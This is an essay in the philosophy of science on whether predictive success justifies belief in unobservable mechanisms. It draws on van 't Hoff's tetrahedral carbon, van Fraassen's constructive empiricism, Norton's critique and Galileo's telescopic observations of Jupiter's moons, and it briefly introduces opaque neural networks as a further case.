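# Does Predictive Success Justify Belief in Hidden Mechanisms? The Galilean Strategy, Its Critics and the Interpretation of Opaque Models

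## What is hidden, what counts as success, and what the dispute is about

Many scientific theories explain what people can see in terms of things nobody can see. Chemists explain reactions in terms of atoms, and physicists attribute the pressure of a gas to molecules striking the walls of its container. Such theories often make correct predictions, and engineers rely on them. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether this success is a reason to believe in the hidden things or only a reason to keep using the theories.

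Chemistry in the 1870s supplies a good case. Chemists knew of pairs of substances that had the same composition but rotated polarised light (light whose waves vibrate in a single plane) in opposite directions. In September 1874 the Dutch chemist Jacobus Henricus van 't Hoff explained these pairs in *A Suggestion Looking to the Extension into Space of the Structural Formulas*. He proposed that the four bonds of a carbon atom point towards the corners of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. If a different group of atoms sits at each corner, there are exactly two possible arrangements, which are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Van 't Hoff also predicted mirror-image pairs of certain allenes, compounds with three carbon atoms in a row joined by double bonds. No chemist had yet separated such a pair. Some sixty years later, Maitland and Mills (1936) reported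 separating one in *Resolution of an allene hydrocarbon into optical antipodes by asymmetric catalysis*.

Van 't Hoff, Maitland and Mills had never seen a carbon atom. One may take Maitland and Mills's result as a reason to believe that carbon atoms exist, with bonds pointing where van 't Hoff put them. One may also take it only as a reason to trust the theory about crystals, liquids and beams of light, and leave the question of atoms open. Much of the dispute is about whether a reasonable person can accept only the second conclusion.

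### Observable, unobservable, hidden

Philosophers in this debate use "observable" more narrowly than scientists do. They call a thing observable if a human could perceive it with unaided senses in suitable circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* lists planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. This usage comes mainly from Bas van Fraassen, whose *The Scientific Image* (1980) set the terms of the modern debate.

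Something can be observable even if nobody has observed it. Before the telescope no one had seen the moons of Jupiter, but they were observable because a traveller who got close enough would see them with the naked eye. Electrons are unobservable because no journey would bring one into view. A bacterium is also unobservable in this sense, although any biology student can find one with a microscope. Scientists would say that the student observes the bacterium, but van Fraassen would say that the student observes an image, and that taking it for a picture of a bacterium is a further step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains. Whether something is observable does not settle whether it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives the example of flying horses, which are observable but do not exist, and contrasts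 them with electrons, which are unobservable but may exist.

The boundary between the observable and the unobservable is vague, like most boundaries in ordinary language, but van Fraassen needs only clear cases on each side. It also depends on the human body, so where it falls is a scientific question. Many critics think a line that depends on human eyesight should have no bearing on belief.

A mechanism here consists of the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour to be explained. Believing in a mechanism therefore takes more than believing in its parts. A chemist could be sure that carbon atoms exist and still doubt that their bonds are arranged in a tetrahedron. A mechanism can also be hidden even though all its parts are observable, as when a clock's works are locked in a case. Someone who opens the case may still not know how the clock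 keeps time.

### Accepting a theory and believing it

A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observables are true. This covers every observable event, past and future, including those nobody will ever measure, so no finite body of data can establish that a theory is empirically adequate. Every true theory meets this standard, but so can a theory that is quite wrong about atoms.

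Van Fraassen's more exact version treats a theory as a family of models. Each model is a structure A = ⟨D, R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, where D is a set of objects and the Rs are properties and relations among them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, D contains both billiard balls and molecules, and "elastic" may apply to either. Removing the molecules and restricting "elastic" to the billiard balls leaves an empirical substructure. The theory is empirically adequate if all actual observable phenomena fit into such a substructure of at least one of its models. This doesn't depend on whether anything in the world corresponds to the molecules, so two theories can agree completely about observable objects and still disagree about unobservable ones.

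For van Fraassen, to accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to doing research within it, using its resources to deal with new phenomena and giving explanations in its terms. A physicist who accepts atomic theory in this sense will talk about atoms but need not believe in them. One difficulty for this account is that scientists often accept theories they know are wrong somewhere, even about observable matters. Van Fraassen's defenders answer that acceptance comes in degrees and is seldom complete.

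Some nineteenth-century chemists came close to this attitude. Görs (1997), in *Chemie und Atomismus im deutschsprachigen Raum (1860-1910)*, quotes August Kekulé, one of the founders of the theory of chemical structure, as writing in 1867 that "I do not believe in the actual existence of atoms". He meant atoms in the literal sense of indivisible particles, and he also called the assumption of atoms "absolutely necessary in chemistry". Unlike van Fraassen, who would suspend judgement, Kekulé disbelieved in such atoms. He also expected, as a realist might hope, that a deeper mechanical explanation would eventually be found.

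Van 't Hoff's successors were similarly divided. *Pragmatism, Belief, and Reduction* (Ramberg 2000) describes how odd the tetrahedron looked as physics. Karl Auwers objected in 1890 that a force acting only in certain directions contradicts the idea of an attractive force. Van 't Hoff himself, Arthur Hantzsch and Emil Fischer set the problem aside and went on explaining compounds, but Johannes Wislicenus expected the theory to reveal the inner parts of atoms. All of them used the tetrahedron productively, so that alone cannot show which attitude is right.

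### Scientific realism and constructive empiricism

Scientific realists hold that the success of our best theories gives us reason to believe what those theories imply about unobservable things. They think that the world exists independently of anyone's mind, that claims about electrons should be read as literally as claims about tables, and that science can give us knowledge of both. Because even very good theories are usually wrong somewhere, most realists claim only approximate truth, and only for mature theories that have survived serious testing. Many now believe only selected parts of a theory. Realists are persuaded mainly by the argument that predictions as accurate as those of modern physics would be astonishing if the theories behind them were far from true.

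Van Fraassen's alternative, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Unlike some earlier empiricists, who treated talk of atoms as a roundabout way of talking about observations, van Fraassen holds that "There are atoms" is literally true or false. He does not deny that atoms exist, but he thinks a scientist can do everything science demands without deciding whether they do. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, and he sees no obligation to go further.

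Accounts differ on how strong constructive empiricism is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the claim that evidence can never entitle us to beliefs about unobservables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a doctrine about the aim of science, which leaves a constructive empiricist free to believe in atoms personally. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus 2003) also reads van Fraassen as permissive, holding that reason allows belief in microscopic organisms but does not compel it. The permissive reading fits van Fraassen's own statements better, and it makes the realist's job harder. Since van Fraassen can agree that belief in atoms is reasonable, the realist has to show that remaining agnostic about them is a mistake.

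The work of Jean Perrin, the French physicist who won the 1926 Nobel prize, shows that the two sides can largely agree about the science. Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the scattering of light by air, and found that they agreed closely. According to Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science*, he concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty", and many philosophers have concluded the same. Van Fraassen accepts the same numbers but takes their agreement to show that the molecular hypothesis is empirically adequate.

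### Four things called success

People call a theory successful for different reasons, and an argument that starts from one kind of success can easily reach a conclusion that only another kind would support.

Fitting known data is the least impressive kind of success, because someone who already has the data can usually construct a theory to match. John Dalton's early nineteenth-century atomic theory explained why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. But *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* points out that the part of the theory that yields these laws of proportion yields little else that anyone could test. A chemist could have got just as far by using the laws and ignoring the atoms.

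A novel prediction is a prediction of something the theory was not built to fit. The result may already be known, provided that nobody used it to construct the theory. Van 't Hoff's prediction about allenes is a clear example, because he built his theory on other compounds and nobody had the relevant result for another six decades. Realists give novel predictions special weight because nobody can have designed the theory to fit the result. However, a successful novel prediction does not guarantee that the theory is true. In 1888 Victor Meyer and Auwers explained the different forms of a compound called benzildioxime by supposing that a single bond between carbon atoms could resist rotation. They predicted a third form and isolated it in 1889. In 1890 Hantzsch and Alfred Werner explained the same compounds by the arrangement of groups around nitrogen, and chemists still accept their explanation.

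Another kind of success is guiding intervention, which means using a theory to change something and get the intended effect. Werner held that in certain compounds six groups surround a metal atom at the corners of an octahedron, and that this arrangement enables some of the compounds to rotate polarised light. Sceptics suspected that the carbon in the compounds was responsible. Werner made a cobalt compound with the right arrangement and no carbon, and it rotated the light. This was a novel prediction as well, so the categories overlap, but it also removed the rival cause. Some philosophers, known as entity realists, base their belief in unobservable things mainly on our ability to manipulate them, and remain doubtful about much of the surrounding theory.

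Wide adoption is another kind of success, and it can grow without the theory becoming any truer. Van 't Hoff's idea spread slowly at first, and the eminent chemist Hermann Kolbe ridiculed it in print in 1877. Ramberg reports that three-dimensional formulas filled the chemical literature by the 1890s. Adoption is some evidence that other people have found a theory to fit, predict or guide well, but they may also adopt it because it is convenient. Fischer stopped drawing tetrahedra in his work on sugars because a molecule with four of them was hard to draw, and the flat diagrams he devised to replace them became famous.

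### From an instrument, and from a theory

People infer what they cannot check from what they can in two ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. The first is to reason from the reliability of an instrument to what it shows. A biologist tries a microscope on things large enough to see with the naked eye, finds that it shows them correctly, and concludes that the bacterium in the image is really there. The second is to reason from the success of a theory to its truth. A chemist finds that a tetrahedral model of carbon keeps giving correct predictions and concludes that carbon atoms are arranged that way.

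Philip Kitcher, in *Real Realism* (2001), used Galileo's defence of the telescope as a model for defending realism in general and applied it to the second inference, provided the success is demanding enough. Magnus replies that the model works well for instruments but poorly for theories. He points out that a microscope is the same piece of glass and metal whatever is on the slide, whereas theories are not made of anything, and successful ones may have little in common besides their success.

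Chemists eventually had both kinds of reason for believing in the tetrahedron. In 1913 William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence worked out from X-ray patterns that each carbon atom in a diamond has four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron. But interpreting those patterns takes a good deal of physical theory, so the two inferences are harder to separate in practice than in principle.

### Neural networks

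A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a common design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the unit passes on 0. The numbers the network computes this way for a given input are its activations. The weights start at more or less random values, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over a great many examples, to reduce errors in the output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anyone with access to the network can print out all of these numbers, which may run to billions, and repeat any calculation exactly. Researchers still call such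 systems opaque because nobody wrote down the method by which the trained network gets its answers, and a list of weights does not show which groups of units work together as parts, what each part contributes, or why the whole produces a correct translation or a false statement.

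## The argument that methods can be checked only on what we can observe

Someone who doubts a microscope can try it on a grain of salt, which anyone can also examine by eye. Nobody can do the same with a virus. Empiricists have long based an argument for caution on this difference. Magnus gives a short version, condensed from a longer one that Kitcher set out in order to attack it:

1. We should rely only on methods that we can check independently.
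2. We can check only matters that we can observe.
3. So we should rely on a method only for its conclusions about observables.
4. So we should remain agnostic about its conclusions about unobservables.

We check a method independently by getting the answer without using it. Looking at the salt through a second microscope of the same design would not count, since both might distort it in the same way. "Method" here covers patterns of reasoning as well as instruments. Kitcher regards van Fraassen as the argument's leading modern defender, although van Fraassen's conclusion is weaker than line 4.

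### The tree and the paramecium

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, compares a reflection in water with the image in a microscope. Someone who sees a tree reflected in a pond can also look at the tree, and can measure how the tree, the reflection and their own position are related. Suppose the observer's eyes are 1.5 metres above the water, and the treetop is 6 metres above it and 20 metres away horizontally. If the pond acts as a flat mirror, light from the treetop leaves the water at the same angle at which it arrives, so the reflected treetop should appear at a spot 4 metres from the observer and 16 metres from the tree (1.5/4 = 6/16). The observer can check this by floating a leaf there, then test the rule again from elsewhere on the bank. Van Fraassen thinks we are entitled to call the reflection a picture of the tree because such relations hold wherever the observer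 stands.

A biologist who calls a microscope image a picture of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, is claiming that similar relations hold between the creature, the image and the eye. But the biologist cannot look at the paramecium separately to measure those relations. As van Fraassen puts it, "You are postulating that these relations hold, rather than gathering information". The theory of lenses predicts the relations, but people have directly compared object and image only for objects large enough to see, and whether the theory holds for smaller ones is the question at issue.

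### Rainbows and other public hallucinations

An image need not be a picture of anything. A rainbow looks like an arch standing over the fields, but it shifts against the clouds when an observer walks sideways, and two people standing apart see it in different places. If it were a thing, all observations and photographs would put it in the same place at a given time. Yet cameras record it, and anyone can confirm that it always lies about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, so it is not a private illusion either.

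Van Fraassen calls such images "public hallucinations". He includes mirages and reflections, but excludes photographs because they are physical objects and after-images because they are private. Some public hallucinations, like the tree's reflection, are pictures of real things, and others, like the rainbow, are not. He puts microscope images in the same class and says we can report them as we report rainbows, without deciding whether they are pictures of anything real.

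He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody can treat a rainbow as a picture of a real arch, whereas microscope images behave just as pictures of tiny objects would. He calls this difference "important but irrelevant for my point". It seems more relevant than he allows, because we learned that there is no arch by moving about and finding that the rainbow did not behave as a real arch would. When a biologist moves the slide, refocuses or changes the lens, the image does behave as a picture of a real paramecium would. The rainbow shows that a public image can be an image of nothing, but it gives no particular reason to distrust the microscope.

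Van Fraassen also proposes thinking of instruments as engines that make new things for people to see, rather than as windows on a hidden world. Seventeenth-century enthusiasts thought of the microscope as such a window, and one of them, Henry Power, expected it to show "the Solary Atoms of Light". If someone scatters iron filings on paper above an electromagnet and turns the magnet on, the filings form lines. A realist may call this a way of detecting an invisible field, but it can also be called a new observable phenomenon that any theory of magnetism now has to fit. The experiment is equally useful for refuting bad theories under either description.

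The philosopher Paul Teller accepted this account for voltmeters and bubble chambers but not for microscopes, because a person looking through one seems to see the paramecium itself. Van Fraassen replies that if we connect the same microscope to a projector, people will readily say they are seeing an image on the wall. In his view, Teller has described how people respond to what happens in a microscope but has not settled what that is.

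### Permission and obligation

According to line 4, we should remain agnostic, but van Fraassen claims only that we may. He imagines a critic who says that if we can treat the images as pictures of real things, and we accept the theory behind them, then we must believe in those things. He replies, "I contest the 'must'".

Van Fraassen's example is the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles and designed an experiment to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory. The result supported Fresnel. Van Fraassen thinks that Poisson's earlier belief was reasonable, but that suspending judgement would have been reasonable too, because nobody forced Poisson to choose. If suspending judgement had been unreasonable, people would sometimes be rationally required to believe what is false, which van Fraassen finds unacceptable. He holds that how far we believe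 beyond our evidence is partly up to us, as long as our opinions do not undermine one another. He respects people who hold "supererogatory beliefs", meaning beliefs beyond those that science requires, and defends people who do without them.

Magnus relates this to William James's remark that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims, which often conflict. Someone who believes in paramecia risks being wrong, while an agnostic risks missing a truth. However, Alspector-Kelly points out in *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?* that van Fraassen does think empiricists must limit their beliefs in this way, though other people are free to believe more.

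Refuting the four-line argument would therefore not refute van Fraassen, who already agrees that we may believe in paramecia. But people who use the argument to tell others what not to believe need all four lines to hold, and both premises can be challenged.

### Checking the eye

We check whether a microscope shows a grain of salt accurately by looking at the salt with the naked eye. But eyesight is also a method. If we must check it independently before relying on it, we need another method, perhaps touch, which then needs its own check. Either the checks never end, they go in a circle, or we stop at a method we trust without an independent check.

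Van Fraassen starts from ordinary objects like trees and tables, whereas some earlier empiricists started from private sensations, such as a patch of green in the visual field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards these "sense-data" as the inventions of "an armchair psychology" and is sure that they do not exist.

In a 2004 paper, Alspector-Kelly argued that a person looking straight at a tree also postulates a relation, between the tree, the visual experience and the position of the body. Trusting the naked eye therefore seems no better justified than trusting a microscope. Martin Kusch replied that nobody can photograph a visual experience, so it is not a public image like a rainbow, and we have little reason to think that any such image comes between us and the tree. Kusch may well be right, but his reply does not provide an independent check on eyesight.

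A better defence is to drop the demand that we check everything first. Van Fraassen writes that our safety lies in "rapid response error correction", not in being faultless. We can then trust our eyes from the start and correct ourselves when something goes wrong. This policy is sensible, but a biologist can adopt it towards a microscope too. Kusch offers a reason for treating eyes and microscopes differently, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. We need a theory of the eye to understand naked-eye observation, but with a microscope we also need a theory of the instrument, so more could be wrong. That is a reason to take extra care with microscopes, but hardly a reason to have no opinion about anything seen through one.

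Scientists also use theories about unobservables to check observations. In *Why not Big-E Empiricism* (2025), the philosopher of science John Norton recalls a 1988 report by Benveniste and colleagues that antibody solutions sometimes remained biologically active after dilution by a factor of 10¹²⁰. Avogadro's number is only about 6 × 10²³, so the diluted solutions were extremely unlikely to contain even one antibody molecule. The referees were incredulous largely because of this count of unobservable molecules. *Nature* published the report with a note of reservation, and a team it sent to the laboratory concluded that the effect was spurious.

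A constructive empiricist can fairly reply that the referees needed only to accept molecular theory as a guide to many other observations, not to believe it. But then we are using theory to check observations against one another, which is much messier than comparing a tree with its reflection.

### Dinosaurs

Dinosaurs are observable in van Fraassen's sense, but no palaeontologist can compare a reconstruction with a living dinosaur. This makes it hard to say what "can check" means in line 2. If we count only checks that somebody could actually carry out, the argument rules out belief in dinosaurs along with belief in electrons. If we also count checks that a time traveller could carry out, we may believe in dinosaurs, but it is unclear why a check that nobody will ever make should give us more confidence in a method.

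Magnus notes that Kitcher raised a similar problem about the moons of Jupiter. The moons count as observable only because a traveller could go and look at them, which raises the question of whether Galileo's contemporaries should have objected that space travel was still speculative.

Gideon Rosen stated the general difficulty in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Our present evidence does not favour either the claim that a theory is empirically adequate (right about everything observable) or the claim that it is right about everything observed so far. If a tie of this sort requires us to be agnostic about electrons, it also requires us to be agnostic about dinosaurs and next year's eclipses.

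Van Fraassen has two replies. In one, he and Bradley Monton argue that if science aimed at truth only about what people have already observed, nobody would have a scientific reason to perform an experiment that produces something new. This explains why science should seek truths beyond what has been observed, but does not show that our evidence for dinosaurs is any better than our evidence for electrons.

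The other reply, from van Fraassen, is that taking one risk in what we believe does not oblige us to take a greater one. The logic is sound. A true theory must be empirically adequate, so the probability that a theory is true can never exceed the probability that it is empirically adequate. But it does not follow that the difference is large, and it might be slight. The reply therefore gives some support to the view that we may limit our beliefs to what we can observe, but none to the view that we must.

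### Whose eyes?

Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that any line between observation and theory is arbitrary. His example, which Norton quotes, is a series that starts with looking through a vacuum and continues through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power one. The series has no obvious point at which observation stops.

Vagueness alone does little harm to the distinction between observable and unobservable things, since van Fraassen needs only clear cases on each side. The paramecium is a borderline case, because the largest are about a third of a millimetre long and people with good eyesight can see them as specks. Van Fraassen could use a virus as his example instead without weakening his argument, and he does not much mind if critics accept what they see through optical microscopes.

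It is harder to explain why a line drawn by human biology should matter to belief. Paul Churchland pointed out that people can change where they are but not how big they are. A distant moon therefore counts as observable and a virus on one's own hand does not, merely because of what humans happen to be able to do. Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye, who would presumably believe in viruses. A human looking into an electron microscope sees by the same process, yet van Fraassen would allow the human to remain agnostic about viruses.

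According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen replies that what counts as observable depends on who belongs to our "epistemic community", roughly the group whose observations we count as our own. If we admit the humanoids, viruses become observable for us. If we do not, we treat the humanoids like humans with microscopes attached, and their reports count as instrument readings.

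This is consistent, but it makes the boundary look unsuited to its role in the four-line argument. The humanoids' reports would be equally accurate before and after we admitted them. If the boundary marked where methods stop being trustworthy, we could not move it by changing our membership rules.

In 1985 van Fraassen also answered that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, so what we can experience should affect what we believe. He later gave this up. Norton quotes a 2007 passage, headed "My Mistake", in which van Fraassen writes that such a slogan "makes no literal sense". Elsewhere in the same work he says that any reason for choosing the observable as the limit must be "not, or not purely, epistemic warrant", where epistemic warrant is support that makes a belief more likely to be true. He now describes empiricism as a stance, a cluster of attitudes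 that includes dissatisfaction with explanations that postulate unseen things. People are free to take that stance, but it gives no one else a reason to think that microscopes become less reliable at the limit of human eyesight.

### Norton's charge of scepticism

In *small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) divides empiricism into two claims. The first is that only experience can inform us about the world. The second is that we can learn nothing from experience except its content. He keeps the first and rejects the second, which he thinks amounts to scepticism about induction, meaning any reasoning from evidence to conclusions that go beyond it.

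On Norton's reading, this scepticism was already present in *The Scientific Image*, although van Fraassen did not yet recognise it. By 1985 van Fraassen was calling inductive logic "a make-believe theory", and in 2007 he denied that there is "such a thing as Induction, in any form". Norton thinks the view should have been called "constructive skepticism".

Norton agrees that induction is fallible, since its conclusions always go beyond its premises. But he denies that this is a reason for scepticism, because a conclusion with very strong support is very unlikely to be false. In *small-e empiricism, Briefly* (2026), he accuses antirealists in general of exaggerating what follows from fallibility. He also denies that support weakens steadily with distance from what people can see. In *Small-r realism* (2026), he points out that the evidence for the conservation of energy is far stronger than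 the evidence for any particular report of a perpetual motion machine, even though the report is closer to experience. In other cases the observation is more secure, so we have to judge case by case rather than by whether a claim is about something observable.

Norton goes further and says that refusing to accept strongly supported conclusions is irrational, which contradicts van Fraassen's claim that agnosticism is permitted. *Why not Big-E Empiricism* uses Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses its conclusion. Norton uses the term "inductive tortoise" for someone who is given strong evidence for the big bang but declines to infer that it happened.

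The charge of scepticism may be too sweeping. Van der Merwe, in *Constructive Empiricism and Logical Positivism*, notes that van Fraassen writes "Induction" with a capital letter for a system of rules, and distinguishes this from a more pragmatic, lower-case induction that does bear on what we should believe. If so, van Fraassen can allow that we learn from experience without such rules. But he would then need to explain why this informal learning should not extend to things we can't observe.

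The comparison with the tortoise is also weaker than it looks. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid deduction, but with induction one can accept all the evidence and withhold judgement on the conclusion without contradicting oneself. Norton defines strong inductive support as support that means "we are authorized to infer" the conclusion, but van Fraassen already agrees that we are permitted to infer it. Norton needs a separate argument that we are obliged to. His argument rests on the claim that being rational includes following inductive logic, and he acknowledges that philosophers have struggled to agree on what that logic is, although he thinks his own account succeeds.

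Still, Norton seems right that fallible evidence can sometimes make agnosticism unreasonable. Suppose a farmer finds blood, feathers and fresh fox tracks in the henhouse and concludes that a fox came in the night. The farmer may be mistaken, but a neighbour who examined the same evidence and declined to form an opinion would seem obstinate. If that is right, van Fraassen was wrong to find it unacceptable that reason might occasionally compel a false belief, since anyone who follows good but fallible evidence could end up with one.

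### From checking to trusting

An empiricist who agrees with the farmer about a fox nobody saw cannot object to belief in electrons merely because our reasoning about them might fail. As Magnus says, the problem of induction affects the unobserved as much as the unobservable. The empiricist has to show a problem specific to reasoning about what cannot be observed.

Some methods fail just beyond the range where people have tested them. A kitchen scale may be accurate up to five kilograms and useless for a fifty-kilogram sack of flour, because its spring will not compress any further. In this case we can say what changes and why it matters. Line 3 of the argument assumes that we should expect a similar failure beyond the limits of human eyesight, or at least that we may not trust a method there until someone has ruled that failure out.

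Kitcher's reply, modelled on Galileo's defence of the telescope, targets this assumption. He grants that we can test a method only by examining its conclusions about observables, but in a passage that Magnus quotes, he denies that "the only conclusions licensed by those methods are conclusions about observables". This reply does not require him to solve the regress about eyesight or to show that the boundary is too vague.

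## Galileo's telescope and the strategy drawn from it

In the summer of 1609 Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, heard about a Dutch device for seeing distant things and built one himself. According to *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010), he began with ordinary spectacle lenses, and by the end of August he could present the Venetian Senate with an instrument that magnified about eight times. In a letter that month he described elderly senators climbing the city's bell towers and using the telescope to see ships two hours or more before anyone could see them with the naked eye. Senators could check what they saw by waiting for the ships to come in, and anyone could check the telescope's view of a distant building by walking over to look, but nobody could check its view of Jupiter in these ways.

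### Four dots near Jupiter

Spectacle makers did not sell lenses good enough for observing the planets, so Galileo learned to grind his own. He said he made sixty or a hundred of the large front lenses, and that only a handful could show what he had found in the sky. Around the start of January 1610, he finished a telescope that magnified twenty times and was sharp enough for observing Jupiter.

Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* follows Galileo's notes over the next few nights. On 7 January Galileo saw three small stars in a line near Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. On the 8th all three were to the west. He took them for fixed stars and supposed that Jupiter had moved, although his tables showed it moving the other way. Clouds hid the sky on the 9th. On the 10th he found only two stars, both to the east, and on the 11th both were further east and one looked much larger than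 the other. He concluded that they were circling Jupiter. On the 13th, after fixing the telescope more firmly, he saw a fourth. In *Sidereus Nuncius* (The Starry Messenger), published in March, he described more than sixty arrangements of these stars over forty-four almost consecutive nights.

Biagioli thinks Galileo's case depended on this record. Early telescopes produced many spurious spots, coloured fringes and double images, so a dot near Jupiter on one night proved little. Dots that moved back and forth along the same line for weeks were much harder to blame on the telescope. In May 1611 the Roman mathematician Luca Valerio argued that the same telescope, pointed in the same way at the same planet, should always produce the same false dots, but these kept changing places. That month Galileo promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed satellites around one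 planet and not around others.

He argued for mountains on the Moon in a similar way. Bright points appeared in the dark part of the Moon, grew, and after two or three hours joined the lit part, just as sunrise on Earth lights the peaks before the valleys.

### Two nights in Bologna

In April 1610 Galileo stopped in Bologna, where his rival Giovanni Antonio Magini, the professor of mathematics, had invited guests to look through the telescope. It was hard to use because it showed less of the sky than the Moon covers, the image moved when the observer's eye did, and even the pulse in a hand could shake it. Galileo recorded two of Jupiter's moons on 24 April and all four on the 25th. Others saw none, or said they saw none.

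Two days later, Magini's assistant, a Bohemian named Martin Horky, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler in Prague that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but badly in the sky, where it showed single stars as double. According to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, Horky and Magini both dismissed the moons as an optical illusion. Horky's complaint was reasonable. Biagioli thinks he was probably right about the double stars, and a telescope that shows one star as two might also show moons around Jupiter that don't exist.

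But Horky had seen more than he told Kepler. In a tract against Galileo a few weeks later, he mentioned seeing two tiny spots near Jupiter on 24 April and four on the 25th. Galileo's log has the same arrangements for both nights, and Kepler noticed the match. Horky's agreement with Galileo made it hard to believe that Galileo was seeing only what he hoped to see, though it did not rule out a fault in the glass, since both had used the same telescope.

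### Kepler and the Roman College

Kepler had already supported Galileo in print, although the telescopes at the imperial court were too weak to show the moons. In a letter of 19 August, excerpted in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*, Galileo called Kepler "the first and almost the only person" to believe him fully. He complained that many people in five Italian cities had seen the moons but remained silent and undecided. Kepler asked Galileo for a better telescope but did not get one. He finally observed the moons from 30 August to 9 September, through a telescope Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in optics, had seen them in May with an instrument he built himself.

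The Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College took longer to accept the moons. That autumn a friend of Galileo's reported that Christoph Clavius, their senior member, had said Galileo must have put the moons into the telescope. The Jesuits saw the dots in late November, but after four nights they were still unsure whether these were planets. They kept recording positions, and on 17 December Clavius wrote to Galileo that the dots could not be fixed stars because they moved relative to Jupiter. The Jesuits' telescopes came from Santini and from one of Clavius's students.

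According to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, by March 1611 the Jesuits had also confirmed the phases of Venus and the strange shape of Saturn, though Clavius still resisted the idea that the Moon was rough. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger* attributes their long public silence partly to strict rules, since the evidence suggests they were inclined to accept the discoveries.

### Saturn's companions

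Galileo misinterpreted Saturn's strange shape. In the summer of 1610 he saw what looked like a smaller body on each side of the planet. Unlike Jupiter's moons, these never moved, so he stopped watching them. When he looked again in 1612, they had vanished. He treated them as satellites and predicted when and how they would return, a prediction that van Helden and colleagues call remarkably accurate.

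Galileo's telescope correctly showed that there was something beside Saturn, but it blurred a ring into what looked like two separate bodies. The ring is so thin that it disappears when we see it edge-on. Christiaan Huygens worked this out in the 1650s. The Jesuits had seen the same odd shape through telescopes made without Galileo's help, but this agreement did not expose the mistake, because their telescopes worked on the same principle and were not sharp enough to show a ring either.

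### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that Galileo's contemporaries had good reason to distrust the telescope. People know what ships and towers look like up close, so they can recognise a distorted image and allow for it. They had no such knowledge of the planets. The Aristotelian physics then taught in universities also held that the heavens consist of a different substance from anything on Earth and follow different laws. On that view, the telescope's reliability for viewing ships gave no reason to trust it for viewing Jupiter, and Galileo had no worked-out theory of optics to show that it was reliable for both. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo won partly through propaganda, and that his evidence became convincing only after people had adopted new ways of interpreting it.

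Biagioli replies that the record does not fit this account. Horky recorded the same spots as Galileo, though he should not have seen them if people needed a new cosmology to see the moons. The Jesuits were not Copernicans, and Santini's letters show no interest in what the moons implied about the universe. Biagioli thinks the people who rejected the moons had not watched for long enough, often because they had little to gain from it. Most of those who did were convinced. Galileo's claims won general acceptance within nine months, even though Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe for about two of those months.

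Quick acceptance does not show that people had good reasons, since fashions also spread quickly. The argument from the dots' motion is a better answer to Feyerabend. That motion was hard to explain by a flaw in the glass, so the argument does not have to assume that a telescope works as well on the sky as on ships. Feyerabend was right that the ships alone would have been weak evidence, but Galileo also had the evidence of the dots' motion.

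### The strategy in three premises

In *Real Realism*, Kitcher drew a general pattern of argument from this episode. On his reading, which Magnus sets out, Galileo started from the fact that unaided sight has no sharp limit, since some people can make out details that others miss. Through a telescope everyone can see those details, and sharp-eyed people can confirm without it that they are really there. This also works for the sky. When Galileo mapped Orion's belt and sword, he plotted the brightest stars by eye and then placed the telescopic ones among them, adding eighty stars to the nine already known. The philosopher Hacking mentions in *Microscopes* that a very few people can apparently see even Jupiter's moons unaided.

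In Kitcher's account, Galileo then attacked the division between heaven and Earth by listing changes in the supposedly changeless heavens. Sunspots are the best-known example. According to the Library of Congress, their movement showed that the Sun rotates, and the spots seemed to change over time. But Galileo's book on sunspots appeared in 1613, more than two years after Clavius had accepted Jupiter's moons, and Clavius had accepted them while still resisting the idea of a rough, earthlike Moon. Evidently, people could trust what the telescope showed at Jupiter without first giving up the old division.

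Kitcher also credits Galileo with distributing telescopes that gave increasingly consistent results. According to Biagioli's history, Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who could endorse his discoveries but would not compete with him for new ones. He kept them from fellow astronomers and left the dimensions of his lenses out of his book. Much of the agreement therefore came from telescopes that other people had built. This weakens Kitcher's historical account but strengthens the argument, because lenses made by others, such as Santini, were unlikely to share the flaws of Galileo's.

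Magnus states the general strategy as an argument about any method, which could be an instrument, an inference from a theory's success or a tool for interpreting a neural network:

1. The method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what we can check without it and what we cannot.
2. The reasons people have given for thinking that the boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.
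3. There is some significant positive reason to think that the method's success carries over to what we cannot check.
4. So the method gives correct answers beyond the boundary too.

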